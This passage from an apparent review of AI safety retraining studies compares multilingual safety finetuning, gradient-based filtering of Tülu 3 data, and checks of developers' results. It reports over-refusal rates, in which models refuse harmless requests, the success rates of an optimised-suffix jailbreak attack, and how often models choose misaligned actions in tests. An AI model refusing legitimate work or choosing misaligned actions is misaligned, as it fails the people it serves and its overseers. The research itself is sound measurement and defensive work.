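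The researchers finetuned several finished assistants on this mixture, including Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. They trained Apertus on all of it and the other two on a sample of 400,000 rows. They then ran DPO on pairs of each model's own answers. For Apertus, only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs concern harmful prompts, because the model rarely complied with such prompts after SFT. DPO therefore mainly taught it to stop refusing harmless requests.

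The table gives average rates on HarmBench prompts in 60 languages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B as released | 21.5% (19.5–23.5) | 2.7% (2.1–3.3) |
| Olmo 3 7B, new SFT | 4.3% (3.7–5.0) | 28.4% (26.0–30.9) |
| Olmo 3 7B, new SFT and DPO | 2.9% (2.3–3.5) | 19.8% (17.9–21.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B as released | 15.9% (13.8–18.1) | 4.5% (3.6–5.5) |
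| Llama 3.1 8B, new SFT | 1.7% (1.3–2.1) | 14.1% (12.3–15.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new SFT and DPO | 2.0% (1.6–2.4) | 5.3% (4.5–6.3) |
| Apertus 8B as released | 10.3% (8.6–12.3) | 10.3% (8.1–12.8) |
| Apertus 8B, new SFT | 3.0% (2.4–3.8) | 13.4% (10.7–16.6) |
| Apertus 8B, new SFT and DPO | 1.4% (1.0–1.9) | 6.3% (4.6–8.5) |

Harmful compliance fell sharply in all three models. Over-refusal fell in Apertus and stayed about the same in Llama, but rose to seven times its starting level in Olmo. The intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training, because the researchers trained each version once with the same seed.

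The over-refusal figures probably exaggerate the problem. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened prompt still looked harmful to them. In a check on Llama and Apertus with a second judge, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared when the researchers counted only outright refusals, because the models were more often hedging or giving part of an answer. Agreement between judges was lower on harmful answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.40 and 0.46 for the two alternative judges), but the results with both still showed that training had reduced harmful compliance.

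The experiment shows that the new training package works, but not which part is responsible, because Neuwinger and colleagues changed the languages, the teacher model and the amount of safety data together. New examples make up 18% of the rows, whereas safety prompts are about 5% of Ai2's Instruct SFT data. A better comparison would give Olmo the same amount of extra training on Dolci with Ai2's own safety examples, and then on an English-only version of the new ones. The test prompts also came from the same template procedure as the training prompts, which may inflate the results.

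### Results by language

The averages conceal large differences. These are the results for Olmo before and after the new SFT and DPO:

| Language | Harmful compliance, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| French | 8.5% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| Korean | 38.6% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| Swahili | 20.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 45.1% |
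| Hindi | 25.0% | 8.2% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Amharic | 5.8% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The released model looks safe in English but complies with more than a third of harmful requests in Korean. The retrained model refuses a similar share of harmless Korean requests. A developer who tested only in English would have missed nearly all of this.

Olmo's harmful compliance rose in Amharic, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. The data alone can't be responsible, because the rate fell from 15.3% to 3.6% for Llama and from 31.8% to 1.3% for Apertus. Olmo's Amharic may originally have been too poor for its answers to be harmful, and training may have improved its Amharic more than its refusal of harmful requests. Someone who reads Amharic could check this by comparing a few dozen answers from before and after training.

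The training carried over to 16 languages for which it included no safety examples. In those languages, Olmo's rate of harmful compliance fell from 15.1% to 3.3%, compared with 24.3% to 2.8% in the languages it trained on. So the model learned something more general than recognising particular translated phrases.

### Comparison with Ai2's own SFT checkpoint

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested Ai2's SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and used it as a second starting point for their training. Fewer than half of the checkpoint's HarmBench replies could be scored, so the results on the held-out WildGuardMix prompts are more reliable.

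| Version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Harmful compliance, all languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's model after SFT | 5.6% | 45.5% | 12.0% |
| Ai2's final model | 15.1% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| New SFT, starting from Ai2's SFT model | 1.5% | 6.0% | 22.4% |
| New SFT, starting from Ai2's final model | 1.5% | 6.0% | 20.2% |

Together, Ai2's DPO and reinforcement learning nearly tripled harmful compliance and cut over-refusal by about three-quarters. This fits the view that a drop in over-refusal keeps Ai2's overall safety score higher than it would otherwise be. Over-refusal also fell on XSTest, where the SFT checkpoint refused 10.4% of harmless prompts and the final model refused 3.2%.

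OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, gives the opposite result, with refusals rising from 10.1% after Ai2's SFT to 52.5% in the final model. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about a fifth of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, which can explain only part of the 42-point rise. A retraining study that used only OR-Bench could therefore misjudge how a stage affected over-refusal, but leaving it out could hide a real problem with some kinds of prompt.

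The new SFT produced almost the same results from either checkpoint, so the new data had much more influence than the starting point. It also undid some of the gains from Ai2's training after SFT. Ai2's final model scored 83.0 on school mathematics before the new SFT and 75.6 after it, close to the 77.1 of Ai2's SFT checkpoint. A developer who adds safety examples at the end of a recipe may have to repeat the stages after SFT to recover those gains.

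### Removing a fifth of Tülu 3's SFT data

Ordinary training examples can also make a model easier to attack, even if none of them looks harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such examples in all 939,343 rows of Tülu 3's SFT data. They used a simpler version of LoRIF, which stores an example's gradient at each layer $\ell$ as two short lists of numbers, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe answer, whose lists are $u'_\ell$ and $v'_\ell$, is then:

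$$s=\sum_{\ell}\,(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)\,(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell)$$

Each layer multiplies the dot product of the first pair of lists by the dot product of the second pair and adds the result to the score. For example, dot products of 0.6 and 0.5 add 0.3. A high total means that training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the unsafe answer more likely. The researchers used only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, so scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs.

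The researchers compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from the Peking University data, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. For comparison, they made versions with a random 20% removed and with the 20% that a language model judged least safe removed. They trained three small models on each version with three random seeds, then attacked the models with an automated method that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

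| Model | All of the data | Judge's choices removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

SafeTulu also did better than random removal, so the choice of examples, and not just the amount of data, changed how easily the attack worked. Its controls and repeated seeds give it the strongest design of the retraining studies for showing cause. Choosing which examples to remove by their effect on the weights also worked much better than choosing them by their content. Scores on general tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

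The improvement is still modest. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%", but this figure is relative and equals about 11 percentage points for Qwen. Even on SafeTulu, the attack succeeds at least 30% of the time against each of the three models.

Part of the gain could come from a larger share of safety prompts in the SFT data. If the filter kept all of Tülu 3's safety prompts, their share would rise from about 12% to about 15%, whereas random removal would leave it unchanged. The filtered dataset is public, so anyone can count the safety prompts in it. A further control could keep every safety prompt and randomly remove as many other examples as the filter removed.

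Reddy and colleagues found that the filter often removed mathematics solutions with Python error messages, word problems with the arithmetic worked out in prose, and simple requests to write a function. They suggest that very direct examples may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but say this isn't established. Removing only the solutions with error messages and retraining would test part of this idea, and their online tool lets others build such versions of the dataset.

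The three models in the table are much smaller than the released Tülu 3, although Reddy and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the smallest Tülu 3 model. Every experiment stops after SFT. Most of Tülu 3's safety loss came later, during DPO, so a better SFT dataset might make less difference to a fully trained model.

*FalseReject* (2025) adds to the Tülu 3 mixture a set of examples designed to reduce over-refusal. Models of several sizes then answered more of the harmless requests that look risky. Reasoning models trained only on general reasoning examples answered nearly everything, including harmful requests. For these models, the main benefit of adding the new examples was much greater safety, and they did not start refusing harmless requests.

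Any of these changes may not work equally well in a different mixture. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out, the chance that a training run fails depends on its data, so a developer who follows a published recipe with new data needs to do several runs of their own.

### Partial checks of the developers' results

None of these retraining studies tries to reproduce a developer's reported safety score, though some check part of a developer's account. Reproducing the score for Tülu 3 8B would mean running SFT, DPO and RLVR on the published data, then using the same six tests with WildGuard as the judge.

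*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) used Tülu 3's released checkpoints without retraining them. On plain prompts, later stages refused fewer harmless requests, as Ai2 had intended. The study also included prompts written in unusual characters that are hard for a model to read. Over the tested stages, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 94% to 73% with one encoding and from 100% to 83% with another. But the model had initially refused many harmless encoded prompts too, and it became better at telling the two apart, so the drop in refusals alone does not show that training made it less safe. With only 100 prompts per condition, the exact rates are uncertain.

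Bhalla and colleagues came closer to a true rerun by repeating DPO from Ai2's SFT checkpoint. They used their own selection of safety tests, so they could confirm the direction of a change but not Ai2's score.

*Alignment Pretraining* compares Ai2's released Olmo 3 7B with the unfiltered model after SFT and DPO on the same data. On the main questions, with a prompt that tells the model it is an AI, Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time and the unfiltered model chose it 41.0% of the time. So the published post-training data doesn't produce Olmo 3's behaviour from every base model of about the same size.

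Several differences could explain the gap. Ai2 trained its base model on roughly ten times as much text as Tice and colleagues did, and the finished Olmo 3 is far more capable, scoring 86% on school mathematics against 35% for their model. Ai2 also started Instruct SFT from the Think model, while Tice and colleagues started from their base model. Ai2 then added reinforcement learning. Testing Ai2's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on the same questions would show how much of the gap that stage explains, and would take a few hours of computing. Measuring the effect of the Think stage would require a new SFT run from Ai2's base model.
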